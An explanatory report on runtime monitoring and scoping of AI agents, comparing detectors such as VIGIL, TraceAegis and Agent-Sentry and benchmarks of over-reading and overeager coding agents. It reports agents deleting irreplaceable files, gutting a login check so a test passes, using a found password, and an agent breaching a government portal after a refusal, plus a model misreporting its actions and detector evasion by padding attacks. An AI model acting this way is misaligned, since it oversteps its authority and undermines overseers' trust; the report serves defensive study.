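The main example comes from a recorded run on dashcam video. The agent had to mark moving objects, which requires an estimate of the camera's own motion. It made the estimate and used it immediately, although the rules required validation first. The final file passed its format check and each call looked normal. The only sign of trouble was the missing validation step.

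VIGIL records each tool call as an event with an action, named values, a status and an output. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) translates the specification into rules about these events, and a solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can all be true together, checks the rules. Most rules take one of six forms, which could cover the June job as follows:

| Form | Meaning | Possible rule for June |
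|---|---|---|
| Absence | This never happens | No call to `approve_payment` |
| Precedence | This happens only after that | No draft before a match for the same invoice |
| Response | That must follow at some point | After reading an invoice, the agent drafts a payment or reports a hold |
| Bounded response | That must follow within a set number of events | The agent retries a failed supplier lookup within three calls |
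| Resolution | Only the state at the end counts | No failed match remains unsettled when the run ends |
| Until | This is forbidden until that happens | After finding new bank details, no draft until a person confirms them |

The rule on matching ties two events to the same invoice:

for every draft *d* there is an earlier match *m* with invoice(*m*) = invoice(*d*)

The solver can test this rule when the agent proposes the draft, so the gateway can still stop the draft. To test a response rule, the solver has to wait until the end of the run, because until then the agent might still do what the rule requires.

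Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 were benign. They compared it with Progent, AgentSpec (which evaluates written rules when an agent proposes a particular action), and a language model that judged the whole run.

| System | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Benign runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
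| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The result strongly supports checking sequences of calls with explicit rules when violations depend on the order of the calls. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the attack, VIGIL did no better than the judging model. The values inside the calls matter as much as their order. Without them, VIGIL caught only 64% of violations in the main test, because it could not check whether a validation and a later use involved the same file.

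In one of the remaining errors, VIGIL missed a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. It detected only one call because both steps happened inside the script. Another error was a false alarm. The specification restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translating model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to one appointment. Someone in the finance department should therefore read the translated rules for June before the gateway enforces them.

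The check added about 4.4 seconds per run, nearly all of it for the translation. A company could do the translation once and store the result. In another test on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. One agent went ahead with a Databricks deployment although the skill required it to stop if a version check failed.

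### A plan fixed before the agent acts

If the agent writes down its steps before it reads any invoices, a monitor can compare what it does with what it planned. CaMeL works this way, so text hidden in an invoice can't shape its plan. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) describes DRIFT as starting with a planned sequence of function calls and a checklist for their values, then validating the agent's actions as it works.

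The company doesn't need past runs or rules for each type of job. The plan is also specific to the request, so a ledger export in June is a deviation even if the agent did one legitimately in December.

However, a plan has to account for what the agent will find. If an invoice cites two purchase orders and the plan allows one reading per invoice, the agent must deviate from the plan to do its job. Sequeira and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark. They use this result to argue for their own system, but the problem affects any task in which the next step depends on what the agent discovers.

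The agent can also write a bad plan. If it plans to draft each payment straight after reading the invoice, it will follow the plan perfectly without matching any invoices. Checking the plan against the written rules would catch this before any work begins, so the company should use both the plan and the rules for the June job.

### Profiles learned from past runs

Learning normal behaviour is an old approach in computer security. Dorothy Denning's paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) started from the hypothesis that security violations appear as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records. Her model kept statistical profiles of how users and programs normally used files and other resources.

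Stephanie Forrest and three co-authors applied the idea to single programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and looked for unfamiliar sequences in later runs. Short sequences were enough to distinguish normal runs of the mail program sendmail from several attacks on it.

CHABADA, which Gorla, Tavecchia, Gross and Zeller presented in 2014, also took an app's stated purpose into account. They grouped more than 22,500 Android apps by the topics in their descriptions, then looked for unusual use of sensitive functions within each group. Sending text messages is normal for a messaging app but suspicious for a weather app. The system flagged 56% of new malware without training on any malware examples. MI9 similarly uses a separate baseline for each goal.

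For an agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the types of event to record. The names of the tools are the minimum. A draft to the wrong supplier looks normal unless the record also includes the values and where they came from.
2. Collect clean runs, which means that someone has to confirm that the agent did the work properly. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) starts with only 2 to 10 correct runs, while other methods use thousands.
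3. Build a model of the sequences. It can be a list of familiar short sequences, a state machine or a graph.
4. Set a threshold for how unusual a run must be before it raises an alarm, using runs that the model has not learned from.
5. Retrain when the tools, the procedure or the agent's language model changes.

A small example with pairs of calls shows what such a model measures. A normal invoice produces four pairs, from "read invoice, read order" to "match, draft". Let the score be

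score = unfamiliar pairs ÷ all pairs

If the agent skips the match, it produces one unfamiliar pair out of three, for a score of 33%. If it reads the order twice, it produces one out of five, or 20%. The harmful deviation barely scores higher than the harmless one because the model measures only how unfamiliar a sequence is. Adding clean runs with repeated reads to the training data would fix this case.

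*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* avoids some of the problem by looking for the steps that successful runs share. It merges the recorded runs into a graph, identifies the states that every path must pass through, and checks whether a new run visits them in a valid sequence. Reading an order an extra time therefore shouldn't cause an alarm, but leaving out the match would. An added ledger export might also pass, so the company would still need the list of permitted tools. The researchers developed the method for testing user interfaces, where the states are screenshots.

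#### TraceAegis

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a learned profile on an agent much like the accounts-payable one. This agent handled purchase requests at a simulated car manufacturer by finding the right category, checking the budget and purchasing method, and submitting a proposal. A second agent directed patients to the right department of a clinic.

TraceAegis uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway can log without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning. It arranges tools in levels by their order in past runs. If two tools appear in either order, as `read_purchase_order` and `read_supplier` might, it puts them on the same level and treats them as interchangeable. It then splits the runs into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions for each one, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics.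 A new run must fit the known structure and meet these conditions.

The dataset has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs contain unfamiliar sequences, and half contain familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. For the purchasing agent, the best version caught 93% of abnormal runs, and 94% of its alarms were correct. GPT-OSS-120B, the language model used in that version, caught only 49% without the profile. Liu and colleagues don't state how many benign runs the models flagged, but their other figures imply roughly 3% to 8% for the two best models across both agents.

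An internal team also attacked a working system that finds software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 manipulated sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before verifying the results. The reported accuracy of 94.3% is the share of manipulated sequences detected, so it doesn't measure how often false alarms occur in ordinary use.

#### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* focuses on where the agent got each value. In the June job, a bank account number from the company's supplier record is normal, while one that appears only in an invoice is suspicious. A classifier examines 17 features of each action, including its position in the sequence, the tools used before it and the sources of its values. If the classifier is uncertain, the system checks the action against a list of known values and then, if necessary, uses a language model.

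Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 5,380 runs from seven agents, of which 2,081 contained successful attacks. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and let 96.4% of benign runs finish. Only 3.1% of the decisions required the language model.

This is a good result, but the classifier learned from labelled attacks as well as normal work, and most companies have plenty of normal runs but few successful attacks. The dataset also combines a limited set of attack goals with many different user tasks, so the test is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model check would not reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real except for the attacker's account number. For the accounts-payable agent, the rule that the account must match the supplier's record is a better defence.

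Learned models can also help predict whether a task will fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learned state machines from past runs and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on telephone support tasks and 0.80 on software tasks. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, an agent can fail at its task without going out of scope, and one that goes out of scope by exporting the ledger may still complete the June job.

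### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 20 of them are outside their mission. A detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

true alarms = 0.90 × 20 = 18

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000

The company gets about 1,018 alarms a day, of which 18 are real, or one in 57. At two minutes each, a day's alarms take 34 hours to review. A detector that caught all 20 would raise the share of real alarms only to 20 in 1,020. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.018%.

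Stefan Axelsson analysed this effect for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that the main limit on such systems is their ability to suppress false alarms, more than their ability to recognise intrusions. In general, if π is the share of cases that are real violations,

share of alarms that are real = π × detection rate ÷ [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

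The published tests hide the problem because they contain so many violations. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. The formula gives a rough idea of how the three systems above would do if only 2% of runs contained a violation:

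| System | Violations detected | Benign runs flagged | Real alarms if 2% of runs are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 96% | 10% | 16% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 93% | about 6% | 24% |
| *Agent-Sentry* | 97% | 3.6% | 35% |

The tests used different tasks and different kinds of violation, so the table isn't a ranking. VIGIL's alerts on published skills were correct 77% of the time because violations were common, with about one run in six breaking a rule. A company whose agents often skip required steps will therefore get a larger share of correct alerts than one looking for rare attacks.

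Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect with their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. One detector used the tools in each run and general features such as run length. It reached an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12 false alarms for every true one. It also flagged 39% of the benign runs designed to resemble attacks, compared with 12% of ordinary benign runs. A month of benign runs with many corrections and repeated lookups could therefore produce far more false alarms than a month with few.

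Fixed rules help because checking them doesn't require estimating how unusual an action is. The rule against drafting without a match will produce a false alarm only if the rule or the log is wrong. A company can stop actions that break such rules and use a learned profile mainly to select runs for later review.

### When the profile is wrong

A learned profile reflects the runs it was learned from. If the accounts-payable agent's profile covers runs from January to May, and no foreign supplier sent an invoice in those months, the first invoice in dollars may cause an alarm even if the agent correctly puts it on hold. If the training runs are too similar, the detector may learn a feature of the dataset that has nothing to do with the violation.

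In experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, none of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo (an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52), although one of them reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. That detector had largely learned to recognise a few fixed phrases in the benchmark's attacks. Other detectors relied on the length of the tools' outputs, which an attacker can control. Adding 1,200 characters to the malicious text reduced one detector's success rate from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. The researchers did not test whether the longer attacks would still deceive an agent.

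If the agent skipped matching for one supplier in several training runs and nobody noticed, the profile will include the omission as normal behaviour. TraceAegis is particularly vulnerable to this because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. The company would have to rebuild the profile without the bad runs. Checking the training runs against the written rules before building the profile would catch runs that skipped a required step, but not faults that no rule covers.

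Replacing the agent's language model can also change its normal sequence of actions. Where the old model handled invoices one by one, a new one might read all of June's purchase orders before looking at any supplier. The results could be identical, but many of the action sequences would be unfamiliar. The written rule on matching would still apply.

Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools that their detectors knew, though they didn't test a change of language model by itself. With all the names hidden, a detector that read sequences of calls flagged 74% of honest runs, up from 4.5%. Training it with some of the names randomly hidden kept its false-positive rate at 7% or less. Changing the threshold afterwards is a weaker remedy. On an unfamiliar type of work, one detector still flagged 22% to 31% of honest runs after the researchers used 200 new, unlabelled runs to restore the old number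 of alarms. Before switching models, it is sensible to have the new one process a month of past invoices in a test environment and to check both the results and the alarms.

More data helps less with rare legitimate work. The finance department exports the ledger once a year, in December, so five years of records contain only five examples, perhaps from several versions of the agent. A threshold high enough to accept the December export may also accept one in June. A separate written profile for the year-end job solves this if the finance department chooses when to use it. If the agent could choose, an instruction hidden in a June invoice could make it start the year-end work.

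## Vague requests and open-ended tasks

The June job is easy to describe because the finance department already knows how to do it. Suppose the head of finance instead asks the accounts-payable agent to "find out why supplier costs rose and fix what you can". Anyone who tries to write an intent record for this request soon gets stuck:

| Part of the record | June matching | Supplier costs |
|---|---|---|
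| Goal | A draft or a hold for every June invoice | An explanation, in unknown detail, and some unspecified fixes |
| Tools | Five, known in advance | Depends on what the agent finds |
| Data | June's invoices, the orders they cite and those suppliers | Perhaps two years of invoices, perhaps contracts too |
| Expected course | Read, match, draft | Each finding suggests the next step |
| Finish | No June invoice remains | The head of finance is satisfied |

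The best place to start might be the ledger export, which is out of scope in June. The request may also go beyond the agent's mission, which is to handle supplier invoices, not analyse costs. If so, someone with authority over the mission would have to agree first.

### Why requests leave so much out

People usually state the result they want and leave the method to whoever does the work. A head of finance who asks an agent why costs rose can't list the records it will need, because she doesn't know the cause. The agent might start with the ledger totals and find that packaging accounts for most of the increase. It then finds in the packaging invoices that one firm billed twice for March and another added a fuel surcharge. Nobody knows until this point that the job requires the second firm's contract.

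Scientists also have trouble defining the scope of open-ended tasks. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026), a position paper on agents at supercomputing centres, lists as an open question how users should specify the scope of exploratory work.

Exceptions are another problem. Letting the agent request a refund for the double billing seems safe unless the firm has already issued a credit note or the company's lawyers are negotiating with it over something else. If 20 such circumstances can each be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations. Most of them need no rule of their own, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones do.

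Sometimes the principal doesn't have a preference yet. Suppose the agent finds a courier that would cut delivery costs by 8% but take two days longer. The head of finance may never have considered whether she would accept the delay for that saving.

Making the goal more precise can also change it. "Reduce supplier costs by 5% this quarter" is easy to check, but the agent could achieve it by holding legitimate invoices until the next quarter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

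### Incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem for decades. When one person hires another, the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. In their example, one party promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither party meant to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

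Some gaps exist because the parties didn't think of a situation, and others because covering it isn't worth the effort. Suppose a rule about insolvent suppliers would take an hour to write and check, which costs 60 euros. If the rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering and a mistake would cost 5,000 euros, the rule saves 5 euros on average, so a sensible manager leaves it out.

Parties also omit terms that nobody could enforce. "Accept a price rise only if it is fair" might express exactly what the head of finance wants, but neither a court nor a gateway could easily verify it. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a third party such as a court settle the matter if it arises.

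Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this analysis to reward functions, which score outcomes for a learning system. They conclude that errors in these functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The same causes affect intent records, but the consequences differ. A system may treat a harmful action as acceptable if its reward function omits the harm, whereas a gateway that refuses everything outside the intent record will block useful work when the record has a gap. The danger is that someone tired of the interruptions will then widen the record to "anything needed to reduce costs".

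#### What fills the gaps between people

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. An employee who looks into supplier costs knows without being told that she shouldn't read her colleagues' private messages, impersonate a supplier or cancel the cleaning contract on her own authority. She can ask a colleague how the company normally handles a disputed bill, and she may lose her job if she oversteps.

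Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems lack this support, and propose research on systems that can connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it. They wrote before today's language models, which have learned much about business customs from text. An agent built on one could probably explain why impersonating a supplier is wrong. But it won't know this company's unwritten habits unless someone tells it, and it doesn't risk losing its job as an employee would.

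Courts are also a poor substitute for a complete record here. After the peas fail to arrive, a judge can work out what the parties would have agreed, but an agent acts within seconds. A later ruling may recover a payment but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential price list to a competitor.

### How vague wording widens an agent's reading

Agents tend to retrieve more than they need when they have to fill the gaps in a request themselves. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 requests across eight areas, including banking, healthcare, travel and staff records, with six tools in each area. Each of 240 tasks appeared in a precise, a moderate and a vague version, and all three had the same minimal set of tools.

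The researchers distinguish three kinds of scope. Benchmark-authorised scope covers only the tools that the user's literal words require. User-preferred scope covers what that particular user would want, and deployment-safe scope covers what the organisation's policy or the law permits. If a customer asks a banking agent to check her balance, the benchmark-authorised scope is a single lookup. She might also want a warning about a large bill due tomorrow, but the bank's policy might not let the agent look for upcoming bills.

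OverAct scores agents against literal scope. This makes the scoring reproducible, but literal scope would be too narrow for an intent model. A literal reading of the clerk's request for June could exclude `read_supplier` and cause an under-grant. Zhang and colleagues' annotators disagreed in a few cases over whether such prerequisite lookups were in scope, and settled every disagreement in favour of the narrower reading.

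The main measure is an excess ratio:

excess ratio = number of tools called ÷ number of tools needed

A ratio of 1 means the agent called the right number of tools, but not necessarily the right ones. The researchers therefore also report the share of needed tools that the agent called. They didn't check whether the agent used the tools correctly or answered the request.

All seven models exceeded the literal scope on average:

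| Model | Excess ratio | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 | 97% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 | 96% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 | 96% |

DeepSeek-v3's low ratio doesn't show good judgement, because the model also missed a fifth of the tools it needed. The table contains no evidence that newer models solve the problem, although it includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

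The wording of the request had the strongest effect. The models called almost exactly the right number of tools when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times as many as the minimal set when they were vague. When one user asked for "an update on my finances", the minimal set contained only the checking account balance, but the agent also retrieved the savings balance, the transactions, the cards and the account details, which include part of the customer's social security number.

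The benchmark gave the vague request in that example the same minimal set as a precise one, but a customer who asks about her "finances" may well want to hear about her savings. The 2.7 therefore partly reflects a very strict standard. To check this, the researchers had people judge 340 excess calls from the user's point of view. The judges considered 93% of the excess calls unwanted when the request was precise, but only 64% when it was vague. For vague requests, they considered 16% wanted and were neutral about the rest. Most of the extra reading was thus unwelcome even when the request was vague, but an agent that stuck to the literal words would have missed some information the user wanted.

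About half of the excess calls retrieved more information from the same subject area as the request, and another fifth anticipated something the user might ask next. The models often chose the same unnecessary tools, so switching models may not help much. Adding tools led to more excess calls, up to a point. When the researchers gave two models 10 to 20 tools from the same area, with more elaborate descriptions, the ratio for moderate and vague requests rose to around 4.

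#### A threshold for calling a tool

Zhang and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of costs. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the task needs a certain tool. Leaving out a needed tool costs c⁻, and calling an unneeded one costs c⁺. The expected costs are

cost of calling = (1 − θ) × c⁺

cost of leaving out = θ × c⁻

Calling the tool is the cheaper choice if

θ × c⁻ > (1 − θ) × c⁺

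Adding θ × c⁺ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

θ > c⁺ ÷ (c⁻ + c⁺)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose omitting a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unneeded one, so c⁻ = 9 and c⁺ = 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If there is a 15% chance that the task needs the tool, leaving it out has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for calling it. The agent therefore calls the tool, even though the task probably doesn't need it.

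A more precise request might reduce the probability to 5%. The expected loss would then be 0.45 for leaving the tool out and 0.95 for calling it, so the agent wouldn't call it. A vague request has the opposite effect because it makes several tools look slightly relevant. If a task needs one of six tools and 34% of the other five exceed the threshold, the agent makes 5 × 0.34 = 1.7 unnecessary calls on average, for an excess ratio of 2.7.

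Agents plausibly behave as if omissions were serious errors, since users notice a missing answer but rarely notice an unnecessary lookup. The model also fits the finding that randomness in the models' output made no measurable difference. But Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the data afterwards and don't claim that agents perform this calculation.

The model also assumes that a given kind of error does the same harm with every tool, which would be a mistake in the finance department. An unneeded look at a purchase order does almost no harm, but an unneeded call to `approve_payment` might do 99 times as much harm as leaving out a needed one, which would put the threshold for that tool at 99%.

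#### Instructions and self-checks

Zhang and colleagues tested five additions to the agent's instructions. The table shows averages over the seven models:

| Instruction | Excess ratio | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
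| State the user's request in a sentence before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask one question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

The exact list worked best, but it required knowing the right tools in advance. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models' use of them rose roughly in proportion to the number added. A broad list therefore does little to prevent unnecessary tool use, and no one could write a narrower one for the supplier-cost question.

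Restating the request didn't help overall, but the average is slightly misleading because DeepSeek-v3 began calling many more tools, including ones it needed. The ratio for the other six models fell a little. Still, an agent can summarise a request correctly and then do more than the request requires.

The researchers also developed SelfAudit, a procedure in which the agent lists the tools it plans to call, identifies the words in the request that justify each one, and removes any tools it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests to four models, SelfAudit reduced the excess ratio from 2.28 to 1.68 and a measure of unnecessary access to personal data by 43%. It also reduced the share of needed tools called from 94% to 89%.

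Removing tools produced most of the benefit. When the agents only had to justify their choices, unnecessary access to personal data rose by 9%, apparently because the models treated having a reason as permission. A single sentence telling them to call only strictly required tools reduced the ratio by 24%, almost as much as the full procedure's 26%.

An agent's check of its own plan is weakest when the request is vague. One user asked for the latest on her social media, and the agent planned five lookups. When it checked the plan, it removed only one, reasoning that "latest" could cover her posts, her messages and changes in her followers, and that "my social media" included the account settings. An agent told to "fix what you can" could justify almost any action in the same way.

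### Overeager actions by coding agents

An agent that reads more than it needs exposes data, but one that changes things can do more immediate damage. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied harmless programming requests that an agent could complete without crossing any boundary. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four products they tested deleted the credentials file.

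Other scenarios show how pursuing a goal can lead an agent to use the wrong means. One user asked an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent rewrote the program's login check so that it no longer checked anything. Another user asked for a program to be deployed to a test server, and the agent found an old database password in the user's command history and used it without asking. Because the agent completed the task, measuring success alone would miss the problem.

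The researchers ran 15 combinations of product and language model on the benchmark's 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs in total. Fixed rules checked each run for forbidden effects, such as the loss of a particular file. Human reviewers checked 50 of the runs. They agreed with 19 of the 25 violations the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed, so the published violation rates may be somewhat too high.

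#### When the request includes the limits

Qu and colleagues first ran 76 scenarios in two versions. One included a paragraph on what the user consented to, and the other left it out. Everything else was identical. The agent was Claude Code, a product from Anthropic, with three different language models:

| Language model | Out-of-scope runs with the paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
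| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6's violation rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, or from no violations to 13 in 76 runs. The agent evidently did not have to infer limits that were stated clearly. A benchmark that states the limits in its prompts may therefore make agents look more careful than they would be with ordinary requests.

The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files and the number of distractions. With GLM-4.6, the violation rate was 14.4% when the prompt gave no indication of the limits and 11.8% when it named what was out of scope. That difference could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues describe the original 76 scenarios as particularly sensitive to the wording. Their results also varied between versions of the test, and in another version MiniMax-M2.7's rate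 without the paragraph was 6.6%, not 21.1%.

Explicit limits are still worth writing, but an agent may ignore them. In one run, an agent deleted a folder even though the request stated the limits and a file inside was marked "do not delete".

#### Differences between products

An agent product consists of a language model and the software around it. Changing the software made a large difference even when the model stayed the same:

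| Product | Violations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With MiniMax-M2.7 | With GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. A company therefore can't assess an agent by its language model alone. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, so staying in scope doesn't seem to have prevented it from finishing its work, although the violation rates exclude its runs that timed out.

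Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues. However, they disabled interactive confirmation for the tests, so users' approvals can't explain the result. Other differences between the products, such as their built-in instructions, may have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Two cases from 2026

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian institution. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

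OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, almost three months after the breach.

A human researcher would normally understand that a request to study public spending doesn't authorise breaking into a government website. Nobody would need to write that down, because the law already forbids it. But after one refusal, the agent looked for data elsewhere and got past the restrictions there too.

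OpenAI found this single incident in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. According to Information Age, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The case therefore shows that a current system can behave this way while pursuing an ordinary research question, but it does not show how often this happens in products that companies can buy.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

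Astra had improved in other ways, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. These claims come from the company's own unpublished tests, so outsiders can't judge the size of either change. They still weaken the hope that more capable models will automatically become better at respecting limits, because the persistence that helps an agent finish a difficult job also helps it get past obstacles that someone put there on purpose.

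### Asking before acting

An agent that receives a vague request can ask what the person meant. In OverAct, instructing agents to ask one question when a request was ambiguous reduced the average excess ratio from 1.72 to 1.09, but it also reduced the share of needed tools that the agents called from 93% to 74%.

Neither number is a fair measure of agents that ask for clarification. When a user wrote "Help me with my trip stuff" and the agent asked which aspect of the trip she meant, the test ended without an answer. Zhang and colleagues recorded this as a failure to call the needed tools, although the agent might have done the job perfectly after her reply. Ending the test there also makes the excess ratio look better than it should, because an agent that stops at a question has called no tools. If agents stopped to ask in 20% of cases and had a ratio of 1.36 in the rest, the average would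 be 1.09. The experiment shows that agents can ask before acting, but not whether they ask good questions or stay within scope once they have the answers.

Questions are most useful when the answers would change what the agent does. For the supplier-cost job, it should ask which period to compare with, whether it may contact suppliers and whether "fix" includes changing orders. It doesn't need to ask whether it may sort the invoices by date. A question is worth asking if

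chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the interruption

An agent that guesses the wrong comparison period might waste ten minutes of computing time, but a wrong guess about contacting suppliers could damage a negotiation.

Opening questions can't cover everything, because some choices arise only after the agent has found something. The head of finance can't decide about the slower courier until she knows about the saving. Her later answers may also widen the job step by step, so successive approvals need their own limits.

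### Limiting effects when the means are unknown

When nobody can list the right tools, the record can instead limit what the agent may bring about. For the supplier-cost job, the limits might be:

| Effect | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reading | Supplier invoices, orders, contracts and ledger entries since January 2025; no payroll or staff messages |
| Changes to company records | None |
| Contact with suppliers | None; the agent may write drafts |
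| Payments and contracts | Proposals only |
| Results | A report to the head of finance |

Within these limits, the agent can export the ledger, compare prices or read contracts in any order. The record can be written before anyone knows which supplier caused the increase.

The coding study gives this approach some support. Each scenario came with a set of forbidden effects, and the researchers verified that an agent could complete the task without causing any of them. An agent can therefore do useful work within such limits, at least in tasks designed with them in mind. But Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if someone can list the boundaries before the run and the log captures the relevant effects. It would miss an unlogged change to an outside service.

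Limits on changes alone would also not prevent excess reading. The banking and healthcare tools that Zhang and colleagues describe only retrieve information, so an agent could call every one of them without changing any records. The reading limit in the table is broad because the question is broad. The agent will read many invoices that turn out to be irrelevant, and the head of finance has to accept that to get an answer.

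Broad limits on effects can still be wrong for a particular task. Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy, for example, made some coding tasks impossible. An agent in that position should report the restriction. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, an agent shouldn't quietly look for another route when a request is blocked. This rule is useful for open-ended work because nobody has to predict the obstacle, but the agent must be able to tell a refusal from a fault. It can reasonably retry `read_supplier` after a timeout, but it shouldn't look for the same bank details elsewhere after the gateway has refused access.

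### Reserving irreversible steps for approval

The threshold formula also suggests when a person should decide. Letting the agent act on a reasonable guess saves time if a mistake is easy to undo, but even a small chance of error may be too much if the mistake is permanent. The tidying agent deleted the only copy of the old-looking file, when it could have moved the file to another folder and asked about it later. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased a company's live database and its backup.

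The best evidence for holding back such steps comes from Zhu and Wang's tests of intent certificates, in which the gateway turned risky changes into drafts and no unsafe action was completed. However, 40 unjustified drafts reached the queue, where someone would have had to catch them. The coding study can't show how much approval helps, because the researchers had disabled confirmation.

Kolluri and colleagues found that an agent finishes few tasks on its own if it must ask for approval before every consequential action. People also tend to approve requests out of habit when they see many of them. A short list of steps that need approval is therefore better than a general instruction to ask about anything important.

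Besides deletions and payments, the list should include other irreversible actions, such as emailing a supplier or disclosing non-public data. The Medicare agent apparently deleted nothing, but nobody could undo its access to the files. Some combinations of actions also need attention. Ten small changes to orders may each be easy to reverse, but together they could cause a supplier to drop the company as a customer.

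### Does tight scope destroy the value of autonomy?

Critics of such limits can point out that people delegate open-ended work because they don't want to supervise it. If the head of finance has to approve every new line of inquiry, she might as well investigate the costs herself. A good human analyst would notice something unexpected in the contracts and follow it up without asking.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Telling agents to access as little data as possible reduced the share of needed tools they called from 93% to 86%, and users did want some of the extra information that agents retrieved for vague requests. OpenAI has had trouble with the same conflict. According to Digital Trends, Jain acknowledged that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

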